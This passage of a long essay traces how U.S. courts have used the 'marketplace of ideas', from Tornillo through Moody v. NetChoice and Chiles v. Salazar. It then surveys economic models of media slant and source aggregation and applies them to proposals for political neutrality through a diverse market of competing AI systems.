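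Burger added that editors facing this penalty "might well conclude" that avoiding controversy was safer, so that a law meant to widen political debate would shrink it. Only this one of his reasons concerns how well the public is informed. His prediction is plausible, but White had dismissed much the same prediction from broadcasters five years before. Opponents of such a law could in principle test the claim by comparing election coverage in places with and without a right of reply.

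The last reason would have been enough on its own. According to the official summary of the decision, the law would fail even if printing a reply cost a newspaper nothing and displaced no other material, because it intruded on the work of editors. (Supreme Court summaries are not part of the opinion, but this one follows the text closely.) Editors decide what goes into a paper and how to treat public issues, "whether fair or unfair". Proof that the market had failed could not save the law, because the Court objected to the government making that choice at all. White, who had written *Red Lion*, joined Burger's opinion and added that other nations' experience gave Americans good reason to keep officials out of newspapers' editorial decisions.

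This explains how the Court could repeat the story of the lost marketplace and still rule for the *Herald*. Supporters of the reply law saw the First Amendment as a promise that varied views would reach the public, so they thought the law should correct any failure to deliver them, while Burger saw it as a limit on who may decide what people read. The ruling fits the modest interpretation of Holmes that Blasi defends, in which open competition is better than official control but not necessarily good.

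Burger's opinion in *Tornillo* leaves much unanswered for someone in a town with one newspaper. The casebook's editors ask how letting that paper print only one side encourages robust debate, and Burger had no real reply. He also did not mention *Red Lion*, although the two cases involved nearly the same duty and reached opposite results. He did refer to Black's footnote in *Associated Press*, which carefully distinguished between stopping publishers from excluding rivals and forcing them to print. *Tornillo* therefore left the government's power to act against monopolies unchanged.

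### Envelopes, parades and cable channels

Later cases applied *Tornillo* beyond newspapers. In 1986 the Court ruled that California could not require a utility to include a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes alongside the company's own newsletter. It held that offering the public a greater variety of views did not justify the order. In 1995 the Court held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston admit a gay and lesbian group, even though they let in almost everyone else.

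An owner who isn't expressing anything has a weaker claim. The Court let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets, and let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters, because neither rule changed anything the mall or the schools were saying themselves.

A harder case arose from a federal law that required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. In 1994 the Court agreed that the law interfered with the operators' choice of programmes, but it upheld the law three years later. Congress was trying to keep local stations in business for households without cable, regardless of what the stations said, and a cable company that controlled the only wire into a home could cut those stations off from viewers. The government may therefore sometimes make a company carry other people's speech, if its purpose is to protect competition rather than to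 correct the company's opinions.

### Texas, Florida and the feeds

Disputes over social media regulation involved all these precedents. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. The Texas law, which covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States, generally barred them from disfavouring a post because of its viewpoint. The state's lawyer explained that a platform could delete every post about al-Qaeda, but could not delete only those that supported the group. The politicians behind the law were open about their purpose, and its main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives.

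One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law. Another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that the platforms' decisions about posts were not speech and that, even if they were, Texas could act to protect a diversity of ideas. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Kagan, writing for the majority, compared Facebook's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page, since the company selects and arranges other people's words into its own product. Texas wanted a different mix of views in that product, but she wrote that it is not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression, or to "un-bias" what it thinks biased.

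Kagan relied on *Tornillo* to explain why the size of the platforms didn't change the result. The Court had spent six pages in that case on complaints about the power of a few media companies, and they had made no difference: "However imperfect the private marketplace of ideas, here was a worse proposal". Kagan agreed that people need access to information from many sources, which she called the whole project of the First Amendment. She wrote that the government may protect that access in various ways, "like enforcing competition laws".

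Kagan's discussion of Facebook's and YouTube's feeds carries less legal weight than its tone suggests. The industry group NetChoice had challenged both laws in their entirety, so the lower courts should have examined everything the laws might cover, perhaps including private messages or customer reviews, and compared the unlawful applications with the lawful ones. Neither court had done this, and all nine justices agreed to set aside both judgments and send the cases back. Kagan's discussion was guidance for the lower courts when they reconsidered the cases, and the Court did not finally strike down either law.

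Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, called her broader statements "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks not needed to decide the case. Kosseff (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, SCOTUS Reaffirms Limits to Government Intervention With Online Speech*, thinks opponents who dismiss them on this ground are too optimistic, because five justices signed the opinion and lower courts will know it. Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, expected a final resolution to take years.

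The guidance also did not cover some important questions. The majority said it was not addressing feeds that only give users what their past behaviour suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, separately asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. However, the older rulings on newspapers, envelopes and parades are binding, and *Moody* mostly applies them.

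### Eight justices profess their faith

In March 2026 the Court returned to the marketplace of ideas in a case about therapy. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support or help someone through a gender transition. Colorado said it was responding to evidence linking such "conversion therapy" to depression and suicide attempts. Chiles argued that the law, as applied to her conversations, punished her for taking one side.

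In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed with her by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law regulated speech according to viewpoint, and that the lower courts had wrongly applied a lenient standard meant for ordinary regulation. He based the First Amendment on everyone's right to think and say what they choose, and on faith in "the free marketplace of ideas" as the best way to find truth. In a concurrence joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, Kagan added that laws favouring one ideology skew the marketplace society depends on to find truth. She thought a law on the same subject that treated all viewpoints alike would pose a harder question.

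Gorsuch's argument follows Holmes's closely. Professional opinion changes, Gorsuch wrote, and in 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's theory, a state at that time could have forbidden counsellors to tell gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. As a second warning against trusting current expert opinion, he cited *Buck v. Bell*, without mentioning that Holmes wrote it. That 1927 decision allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman whom officials considered mentally unfit.

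Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the marketplace was the wrong comparison. She argued that Chiles was "not speaking in the ether" but treating children under a state licence, and that a profession that enforces standards has to regulate what its members tell patients. Her argument has some force even for people who like the majority's result. A teenager in a counsellor's office cannot easily test what he hears against rival opinions, and he may be harmed before he learns that the advice was bad. Gorsuch replied that malpractice law already deals with harmful advice and, unlike Colorado's law, requires proof of injury.

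The ruling was also narrower than its language. Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the strictest standard, which laws rarely survive, and strongly hinted that this one would fail. Gorsuch offered no evidence for the "faith" that open competition leads to truth, and the case didn't require any.

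### Open the market, leave the speech alone

Courts have generally upheld measures that remove private barriers to competition, as in *Associated Press* and, less easily, the cable cases. Outside broadcasting, they have mostly struck down orders that require private speakers to balance what they say. *Red Lion* allowed such requirements for broadcasters because frequencies were scarce, a condition the Court has not found elsewhere.

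The purpose of a measure matters as much as its form. The cable rules and Florida's reply law both made companies carry material they hadn't chosen, but the courts upheld only the cable rules, because Congress could justify them without judging which views the public was missing. Texas had no such justification. A government that wants more variety therefore has the strongest legal case when it acts against agreements or monopolies that keep competitors out, and it has to accept whatever those competitors choose to say. For example, it can stop the owner of a town's only newspaper from conspiring to exclude a rival, but it can't make the paper print the other side.

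## When competition among viewpoints informs people well

Supreme Court justices could profess faith in the marketplace of ideas without evidence, but expecting competition to leave the public well informed is a factual prediction that could be wrong. Holmes was more tentative about the marketplace idea than the judges who quote him. In *Holmes's Other Metaphor*, Healy (2020) points out that Holmes wrote only that people "may come to believe" in free trade in ideas, and that he never again compared free speech to a market. Holmes seems to have taken the phrase "free trade" from a biography of Adam Smith he had recently read.

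Economists have worked out some conditions under which competing sellers of information leave people with the truth, and others under which they sell each group the version it already prefers.

### What a market in ideas has to assume

*The Marketplace of Ideas* (Ingber, 1984) sets out the assumptions behind the market comparison. A discoverable truth must exist, and it must look the same to people with different incomes, upbringings and social roles. Otherwise discussion won't settle their disagreements, and the view with the most power behind it will prevail. Audiences must also judge an idea separately from how it is presented, or whoever has the best advertising will win. And speakers need access to an audience, which Ingber thought expensive technology and concentrated media ownership denied to poor and unpopular groups.

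Ingber argued that these assumptions fail in practice, and that the failures mostly favour ideas that suit people who already hold power. He found the same bias in Holmes's danger test. It lets the state restrict speech just when listeners are about to act on it, so it protects radical speech mainly while nobody is likely to act on it. His claim of bias is hard to test, though, since an unorthodox idea can also fail because it is wrong.

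The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox made a more basic objection in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996). They concluded that economic theory doesn't support the claim that people will hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulate speech, partly because people misunderstand what a competitive market maximises. Under ideal conditions, such a market gives buyers what they are willing to pay for at the lowest cost, even if what they want is horoscopes.

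Real markets for information also fall short of the ideal. People who buy a kettle soon find out whether it works, but people who buy a newspaper don't know beforehand what they will read in it and, as Goldman and Cox note, may be unable to tell afterwards whether it was true. They cite George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average quality falls. The quality of journalism could fall in the same way, since careful reporting costs more than careless reporting and readers may not see the difference.

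Courts also use competition to find facts, but under rules that newspapers and pamphleteers do not face. The jury must hear both sides, witnesses who lie risk prosecution, and a federal judge can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead. Goldman and Cox end by comparing the free market in speech with this adversarial system.

In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), the economist Ronald Coase thought people should look at both markets in the same way. He described what he took to be the ordinary Western view. On this view, consumers of goods choose badly, producers are unscrupulous and the government is competent to correct them. In the market for ideas, consumers choose wisely, publishers act in the public interest and the government can't be trusted. Coase saw no fundamental difference between the markets that could justify these opposite assumptions.

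Coase then applied the economist's usual reasons for regulation to ideas. People who spread an idea don't bear the harm it does or receive the value of the good it does. The public is hardly better at judging economic policies than at choosing food. As for fraud, he remarked that newspaper articles and politicians' speeches sometimes seem to consist of little but false and misleading statements. By these tests the case for intervention is stronger for ideas than for goods, yet everyone would laugh at a Federal Press Commission modelled on the agency that regulates advertising.

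Coase attributed the double standard to self-interest and self-esteem, since intellectuals trade in ideas and would rather see other people regulated. His best evidence came from British newspapers, which supported the BBC's monopoly on broadcasting mainly because they feared that commercial stations would compete for advertising. The newspapers also managed to restrict the BBC's news, and for a time it could broadcast none before 7 p.m. Coase acknowledged, however, that a doctrine can benefit its advocates and still be sound.

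He wanted people to apply the same view of government competence to the markets for goods and ideas. He suggested that someone who thinks officials are moderately capable and honest should want less regulation of goods and perhaps more regulation of ideas, though he did not ask for censorship.

American law regulates information most closely in markets. Joo (2014), in *The Worst Test of Truth*, points out that mail fraud and securities laws are based on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth. A company selling shares can't publish false accounts and leave its rivals to correct them. Taken literally, the comparison between speech and a market therefore supports some regulation of speech.

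### Whether a censor would do better

Many defenders of the marketplace argument can accept most of this and still argue, on a modest reading of Holmes, that official control would be worse. Even Ingber, who called the marketplace a myth, rejected other people's proposed reforms as unworkable and dangerous. Goldman and Cox give two reasons to distrust the state as a judge of truth: it often has an interest in the answer, and it may not be good at judging.

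Eugene Volokh, a law professor, defended the search for truth as a reason to protect speech in *In Defense of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2011). The defence needs only to show that a ban would weaken the evidence people use to decide what to believe, even if true ideas sometimes lose. Suppose Congress made it a crime to say that a certain vaccine is dangerous. Even if the vaccine were safe, parents could no longer take doctors' silence as a sign of safety, because a doctor who found a problem would risk prosecution for reporting it. Mill made the same point when he wrote that people are justified in acting on an opinion because others are free to contradict it. This reasoning can hold even if Ingber's doubts about ordinary audiences are right, because it requires only that some specialists check claims and are free to object.

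Bans can also weaken people's defences against lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. Ho and Schauer (2015), in *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas*, reason that when such lies are legal and common, people become more sceptical and someone has a motive to publish a searchable list of real medal winners. Fewer lies might then succeed in the long run than under a ban. The justices disagreed about whether such a list was practical, so the case illustrates how the effect could arise but not how large it would be.

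Some critics note that the institutions best at producing knowledge, such as scientific journals, reject most submissions. *The First Amendment, the Courts, and "Picking Winners"* replies that the marketplace theory never required private institutions to be neutral and is meant to guard against the special dangers of government interference. A journal can reject a bad paper because the author can submit it elsewhere.

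FIRE gives up the claim about truth almost entirely. One of its writers concedes that the flat Earth theory seems never to die out despite the evidence, and values free speech mainly because it lets us learn what other people actually think. Knowing this is useful, but a voter can't learn from it how a higher minimum wage would affect jobs.

The older claim that truth wins in the end is nearly impossible to check. Ingber observed that critics point to the short run, often citing Nazism, while defenders appeal to a long run whose length nobody specifies. The case for competition over censorship is stronger, but what people believe without government intervention depends on what sellers of information gain by publishing and what their audiences want.

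### Rivals who can prove what they say

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the marketplace argument its most favourable model in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, someone has to make a decision, and the people who know the facts care about the outcome. These people can reveal or hide evidence but can't fake it.

When only one party is informed, the outcome depends on how wary the listener is. A man selling a used car, for example, can choose whether to show its service record. If he doesn't, a wary buyer assumes the record is bad. Owners of the best cars therefore show their records, which lowers the average quality of the cars whose owners stay silent. Owners of the next-best cars then do the same, and this continues until only the owners of the worst cars stay silent. Economists call this "unravelling". Goldman and Cox doubt that it happens widely,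 because it requires that buyers can verify what sellers disclose and that someone punishes lying.

Milgrom and Roberts then considered a naive listener who takes the evidence at face value and never wonders what is missing. Competition can protect her. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a bridge, which a construction firm wants and a ferry company doesn't. If the council has seen only the firm's traffic forecasts, but the full evidence would lead it to vote no, the ferry company will produce the cost estimates. Whenever the council is heading for a decision it wouldn't make with all the facts, either the firm or the ferry company gains by revealing more, so the disclosures stop only when the council reaches the decision it would make with full information.

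The council doesn't need to be clever or know which side to distrust, but the two sides' interests must be opposed enough that any other decision leaves at least one of them worse off than the fully informed one would. Then someone always has a reason to speak. If a flood report would lead the council to close the whole riverbank and ruin both companies, neither will mention it. For the same reason, newspapers that depend on the same advertiser could keep quiet about news that would hurt it.

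The result also depends on evidence that the council can check. If the companies could invent figures, the council would have no way to choose between them. *The untestable marketplace of ideas*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises an essay arguing that the First Amendment gives surprisingly shallow protection to scientific discovery. Freedom to announce a finding does little for the Milgrom and Roberts mechanism if people can't do the work needed to test the finding.

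### Readers who want agreement

*The Market for News* (2005), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, assumes that readers care about accuracy but also like to see their beliefs confirmed. A newspaper that wants to sell to these readers has to balance the two.

Their model treats a news question as a point on a line. Let d be what the evidence shows and b what the reader already believes. The newspaper prints d + s, where s is the slant it adds. The reader dislikes slant, with weight a, and dislikes being contradicted, with weight c. Her total displeasure is a·s² + c·(d + s − b)², and the slant that makes it smallest is

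s = c(b − d) / (a + c).

The newspaper therefore reports something between what the evidence shows and what the reader believes, and the more she values having her belief confirmed, the closer the report is to that belief.

Suppose a scale measures how good a policy is, the evidence puts it at +4, and readers value accuracy and confirmation of their beliefs equally. If every reader believes the answer is +10, a newspaper will print +7. A second newspaper will also print +7 and compete on price, so readers will pay less for the same slant.

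If readers' beliefs are instead spread evenly from −10 to +10, a single paper trying to sell to everyone aims at the middle and prints +2. Two competing papers move apart. Each aims beyond its most extreme readers, at +15 or −15, because a reader who would hate the other paper will pay more for this one. One paper prints +9.5 and the other −5.5, so competition has made both less accurate than the single paper was.

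Only someone who reads both papers can correct for their slant. The average of their reports is +2, which is much closer to the evidence than either report but no better than what the monopoly printed. To get to +4, she also has to know how strongly the papers slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs. Mullainathan and Shleifer concluded that a reader with access to all the papers could get an unbiased picture, and that variety among readers matters more for accuracy than competition does. Their result comes from readers' taste for confirmation. If c is zero, every paper prints the evidence unslanted.

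In this model, newspapers slant the news to suit their readers, so those readers have no complaint. Newspapers can therefore gain readers by informing them less well, which is a problem for the reward-for-accuracy condition.

### Readers who learn the facts later

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that newspapers may slant the news even when readers want only the truth. Readers in their model don't know which outlets are good, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports sound plausible. An outlet that contradicts what readers believe looks less competent to them.

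Suppose readers think it 70 percent likely that a foreign government has a secret weapons programme. Half of all outlets are excellent and always get such stories right, while the rest are ordinary and get them right three times in four. If outlets report what they find, a reasonable reader who sees a story confirming the programme will raise their estimate of the chance that the outlet is excellent from 50 to about 54 percent. A story denying the programme will lower that estimate to about 43 percent. When an ordinary outlet's reporters find no programme, they are more likely right than wrong, but publishing the finding will hurt the outlet's reputation, so it is tempted to print what readers expect.

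Now suppose that inspectors will settle the question within a month. If an outlet wrongly reported a programme, readers will know that it is not excellent, since excellent outlets are never wrong. If it correctly denied the programme, readers will raise their estimate of the chance that it is excellent to 57 percent. Under these odds, an ordinary outlet does better, on average, by printing what its reporters found.

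Slant shrinks in this model because readers find out who was right. Competition can make that more likely, since a rival may publish evidence that exposes a mistake. Gentzkow and Shapiro expected less slant in weather and sports reporting, where readers soon learn the result, than in coverage of a distant war or the effects of a tax policy, which readers may never be able to check.

The two theories of slant call for different remedies. Better checking should help if readers want the truth but judge outlets by how plausible their reports seem. It will do much less for readers who are paying for reassurance, because accuracy isn't their only reason for choosing a paper. The two groups are hard to tell apart from sales figures, since both buy papers that agree with them.

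### Five sources and a majority

Combining sources can improve accuracy even if no single source improves. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic arithmetic in 1785. Take a yes-or-no question and five sources that each answer correctly 70 percent of the time, with mistakes that are independent of each other. The majority is right if at least three sources are right:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
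- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

Adding these gives 0.837, so someone who follows the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. With eleven such sources, the figure is about 92 percent.

The whole gain depends on the papers being independent. If all five papers copy the same report, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70 percent of the time. Even if only three print the same news agency's story, those three always form a majority, and the two papers that sent their own reporters can't change the result. The same reasoning applies to AI models that make the same mistakes.

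Sources can also share errors without copying each other. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers whose readers all hold the same belief will slant the same way, so a majority of them will be confidently wrong on some questions. If each of five independent sources is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right just 32 percent of the time, which is worse than trusting one of them. The calculation also assumes that the reader consults all five. Someone who reads only one newspaper, which is right 70 percent of the time, gets that same accuracy however many others are on sale.

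Research on groups of people fits this arithmetic fairly well. Ho and Schauer report that groups tend to beat individuals on tasks with a factually correct answer, such as maths problems. Groups do worse when only a few members know the crucial fact, because discussion tends to dwell on what everyone already knows. In a 2011 experiment that Ho and Schauer cite, groups' collective estimates became less accurate when members could see one another's guesses.

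### What happened when newspapers competed

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether real newspapers follow their readers' politics. They searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans said "death tax", for example, where Democrats said "estate tax". They then counted these phrases in more than 400 American daily newspapers and scored each one by how closely its language resembled that of congressional Republicans or Democrats.

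Within a single metropolitan area, right-leaning newspapers sold better in more Republican postcodes, which suggests that readers prefer papers that share their politics. The papers seemed to respond to this preference, since readers' politics accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant and the owner's identity for far less. On average, a paper's slant was close to the one that would have earned it the most money.

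This is decent evidence that customers influence slant, and it should ease some fears about owners imposing their views on a whole chain. The study leaves most of the variation in slant unexplained. Because it measured vocabulary, it doesn't show which newspapers had their facts right. It also doesn't settle whether readers wanted agreement or mistook it for quality.

A new newspaper does not always increase the amount of news. Julia Cagé's *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* (2020) uses data from 1944 to 2014 to compare French counties where a new local paper opened with similar counties where none did in the same years. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. After a new paper opened, the average paper employed substantially fewer journalists, and papers carried fewer articles and less hard news. Election turnout also fell.

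Cagé's explanation is that newspapers took readers and revenue from each other. A reporter's salary is the same whether 10,000 or 100,000 people read the article, so a paper that loses half its readers can afford fewer reporters. The damage was worse in counties where residents were similar, because papers had to compete for the same readers. It was small in more varied counties, where each paper could serve a different group. Her finding is evidence against using the number of competitors to measure how well a market informs people.

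In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied openings and closures of American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004. One more newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, but most of that came from the first newspaper in a town, and the second and third added much less. Together, the studies suggest that going from no newspaper to one does more good than going from one to two. Both measured political participation by turnout, though people can vote without being well informed.

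More owners do not guarantee more variety either. The economist Peter Steiner showed in 1952 that several competing radio stations might all broadcast the most popular kind of programme, while one company that owned them all would vary the programmes so that its stations did not compete for the same listeners. Ho and Schauer describe the later evidence on antitrust, media regulation and diversity of ideas as mixed.

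### Testing whether true ideas win

Ho and Schauer tried to test the marketplace of ideas more directly. They separated three claims that people treat as one: that an idea's truth makes people more likely to accept it, that open debate leads a society towards the truth, and that many people judge better than one expert.

The evidence for the first claim is weak. People tend to believe confident speakers, but confidence is a poor guide to whether the speaker is right. Repetition, charisma and the listener's loyalties also influence belief. True statements may still have some advantage, but these influences could easily outweigh it.

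Groups can discard a planted falsehood without arriving at the truth. In a study that Ho and Schauer describe, people judged an optical illusion in groups that included planted members who gave false answers. The researchers gradually replaced the members, as generations replace each other in a society. The false answers influenced newcomers for a while and then faded, as Holmes would have expected. But the groups returned to the answers people would have given without the planted members, which were also wrong.

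Laboratory studies rarely compare free debate with a realistic form of censorship, and they last hours, whereas Holmes was thinking of generations. Ho and Schauer therefore looked for real changes in the law. They found a state that had gone from almost no online records of campaign donations to a searchable database within a year, and hoped to see whether campaign advertisements became more truthful. But the advertisements contained more embellishment than lies, and they were too hard to check.

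Many states ban campaigning within a fixed distance of a polling place, often 100 feet. Using the addresses of more than 1.3 million voters in Manhattan and in Hudson County, New Jersey, researchers compared 2012 turnout among people who lived 60 to 100 feet from a polling place with turnout among those who lived 100 to 140 feet away. If campaign signs and volunteers remind people to vote, turnout should be lower inside the restricted zone. It was in Hudson County, where the comparison covered about 6,500 people, but not in Manhattan, where it covered nearly 45,000. The Hudson County result also depended on the statistical method: in one model, turnout dropped dramatically at the boundary, while in another it didn't drop there but still dipped further inside the zone.

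Their other case was a 2000 Massachusetts law that restricted protesters from approaching people near abortion clinics without consent. If more speech always persuades more people, a limit on anti-abortion speech should have left the abortion rate the same or higher. Ho and Schauer compared Massachusetts with a weighted combination of other states and found that the rate, if anything, fell. They suggest that the law may have pushed opponents from loud protest towards quiet conversation, which could be more persuasive, but this is a guess based on one state.

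## Balance from many biased AI systems

Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader could correct for slant by reading several newspapers. In March 2025, Fisher and colleagues proposed a similar idea for AI, neutrality through diversity.

They argue that no single system can be neutral, partly because moderate answers and refusals also favour someone. They add that the ideal of neutrality itself puts some values, such as tolerance and civility, ahead of others. Nobody could confirm that a developer had achieved it, because that would require either foreseeing every effect of an answer or knowing what the developer really intended. And because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular voter a slanted answer.

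These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but one system could still be much more neutral than another. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality at three levels.

In a single answer, a system can refuse a political question, set out every reasonable view, or take a side and label the answer as biased. It can also avoid the question by saying something related. Asked how much of the budget should go to schools, for example, it might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. For a whole system, a developer can make it treat all users alike, have it mirror each user's politics, or publish its leanings. For all the systems in use, Fisher and colleagues propose only neutrality through diversity.

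They take that idea from Holmes's dissent in *Abrams*, which they read as arguing that the best ideas naturally prevail through diversity and competition. Holmes was less confident than that, and he was describing a different process. If worse ideas lose out, opinion should narrow over time, but neutrality through diversity works only while the variety lasts. The press, which they also cite, is a better model because readers can combine outlets that keep disagreeing.

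Fisher and colleagues expect people to use a varied market either by combining information from several systems or by choosing one that suits them. Only combining gives balanced information. Someone who picks a chatbot that matches her politics gets much the same information as she would from a single system that mirrored her views, and Fisher and colleagues concede that mirroring can reinforce bias and cut people off from opposing views.

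They concede other drawbacks. Contradictory answers may confuse people, and a large number of systems may overwhelm them. Social and economic barriers may keep some groups from having a system that represents them. A push for variety could also let in unsafe systems that spread misinformation. Users would need to know how each system leans, which developers don't usually disclose. In early 2025 the necessary variety didn't exist, since most models leaned liberal.

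### Variance and balance

Fisher and colleagues also state their idea as a formula. A set of n systems is approximately neutral on a question x if

Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k,

where Mᵢ(x) is the answer of system i and k is a minimum level of diversity. They define Var only as "a measure of diversity" and leave k to whoever applies the test. The obvious choice for Var is the statistical variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean.

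Suppose researchers score each answer from −1, as far left as possible, to +1, as far right as possible. Here are two imaginary markets with five systems each:

| Market | Slants of the five systems | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.36 |
| Even | −0.4, −0.2, 0, +0.2, +0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the lopsided market passes and the even one fails, although four of the five systems in the lopsided market lean the same way by the same amount. Squaring the distances gives outliers so much weight that the +0.9 system alone accounts for 80 percent of the variance.

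The formula also leaves out how many people use each system. If the +0.9 system accounts for 2 percent of use, the average slant users encounter is 0.98 × (−0.6) + 0.02 × 0.9, or about −0.57. Weighting the variance by use cuts it from 0.36 to about 0.04, so the lopsided market is less varied than the even one if the systems in the even market are equally popular.

The mean isn't enough either, because two equally popular systems at −1 and +1 have a mean of 0 even if each person uses only one of them and gets only extreme answers. A better measure would separate the variety of answers each person sees from the differences between people. If a −0.5 system and a +0.5 system each get half of all use, the variance weighted by use is 0.25 whether each person uses only one system or divides their questions equally between the two. In the first case, all of that variance lies between people, while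 in the second, each person sees all of it.

Researchers would also have to look at the arguments behind the scores, because a system that scores 0 may have presented both sides well or said nothing useful. Questions of fact need separate treatment. Fisher and colleagues themselves hold that a question such as where to vote calls for a plain answer, and if systems give conflicting answers to it, some of them are wrong.

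Variance does have one advantage in that it doesn't depend on where zero falls on the scale. Moving every score 0.3 to the right would give the lopsided market a mean of 0 and leave its variance unchanged. Authors who deny that the political spectrum has a neutral point have good reason to avoid a measure that needs one. Measuring balance requires choosing a centre, and partisans will dispute the choice.

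Variance could also rise because systems are learning from politically separate audiences. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback derived from opinion surveys. One copy learned from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic, and the other from one that was 90 percent Republican. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the differences followed party lines on average in every run.

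The researchers made the audiences much more one-sided than they would expect today, so the experiment tested what feedback can do. In a smaller experiment, with one model and a single run per setting, they replaced each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole population. Disagreement fell from about 32 percent to 4 percent. Companies that pooled feedback this way might keep their users on more common ground, but the result would be less neutral under the formula.

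### Biased sellers and a careful user

A diverse market might also change how the AI systems in it behave. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen. A user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. Several AI providers know more than she does, and each wants to influence her choice. The providers first fix how their systems will respond. The user then learns how each system behaves and decides how to use them.

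In their example, a doctor consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose that for a certain patient drug A is worth 0.6 and drug B is worth 0.5, and that each company adds 0.3 for its own product. The maker of B then values A at 0.6 and B at 0.8, so it wants the doctor to prescribe the worse drug. The maker of A values A at 0.9 and B at 0.5. Averaging the two companies' values gives 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B, which ranks A first by the correct margin of 0.1.

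Collina and colleagues require something like this to hold in general. Some weighted average of the providers' interests must match Alice's, apart from a constant c and an error no larger than ε:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here u is what Alice gains, Uᵢ is what provider i gains, and the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. In geometric terms, Alice's interests must lie inside the range that the providers' interests span, or close to it. No single provider has to share them.

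If the condition holds, Alice does almost as well as she would with a system designed entirely for her. Her loss is at most 2ε in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its system alone. If she were doing worse than that, any Bob could offer the ideal system, and she would use it. Her gain would be close to a weighted average of the Bobs' gains, so at least one Bob would gain by switching, and the original situation could not have been an equilibrium. For example, if every system recommended drug A to every patient, the maker of drug B could do better by offering honest advice, which would win it the patients who need drug B.

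The same bound holds if Alice tests all the systems once and then uses only the best one. If she instead consults all of them before every decision, the result also requires that an ideal system could tell her the best action. In another version, she makes some mistakes in choosing, and the possible loss is larger.

The condition tests whether the providers' slants can be weighted to cancel out, which variance doesn't measure. Suppose each provider wants Alice's conclusion to differ from the evidence by the provider's own slant, and its loss grows with the square of any departure from that target. The lopsided market then satisfies the condition exactly, because 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0. The +0.9 system's having only 2 percent of use doesn't change this, because the result depends on what providers want, not on how popular they are. If every provider's slant lay between −0.6 and −0.1,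 no weighting would reach zero.

Interests that all the providers share don't cancel either. AI companies might all profit from lighter regulation of AI, just as the builder and the ferry company in the Milgrom and Roberts example might both want to hide a flood report. Adding more companies with the same interest would not help Alice.

Collina and colleagues checked whether useful combinations exist. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt, had a model judge moral scenarios and rate films under each one, and looked for the weighted combination that came closest to a target set of answers. The target for the films was real people's average ratings, but for the moral scenarios it was only the answers from another AI prompt. The best combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single version on the moral scenarios and over 70 percent less on the films. A simple average did poorly,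 and on films it was worse than the best single version. Averaging the answers of five chatbots is therefore no substitute for the competition in the theory.

In a similar test on survey data, combinations of language models came closer to individual Americans' opinions than any single model did. In simulations of the competition itself, with up to six providers and mostly invented payoffs, Alice always did at least as well as the theory predicted. Adding a second provider helped her significantly in most cases.

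In the model, Alice has to know how every system behaves, use each one as well as anyone could, and draw the right conclusions from its answers. A doctor who sees whether patients recover might come close to this, but a voter asking about the minimum wage will probably never find out which chatbot served her best. The model also leaves out any preference for being agreed with, because Alice cares only about what she does and how it turns out. The paper describes its analysis as "highly stylized".

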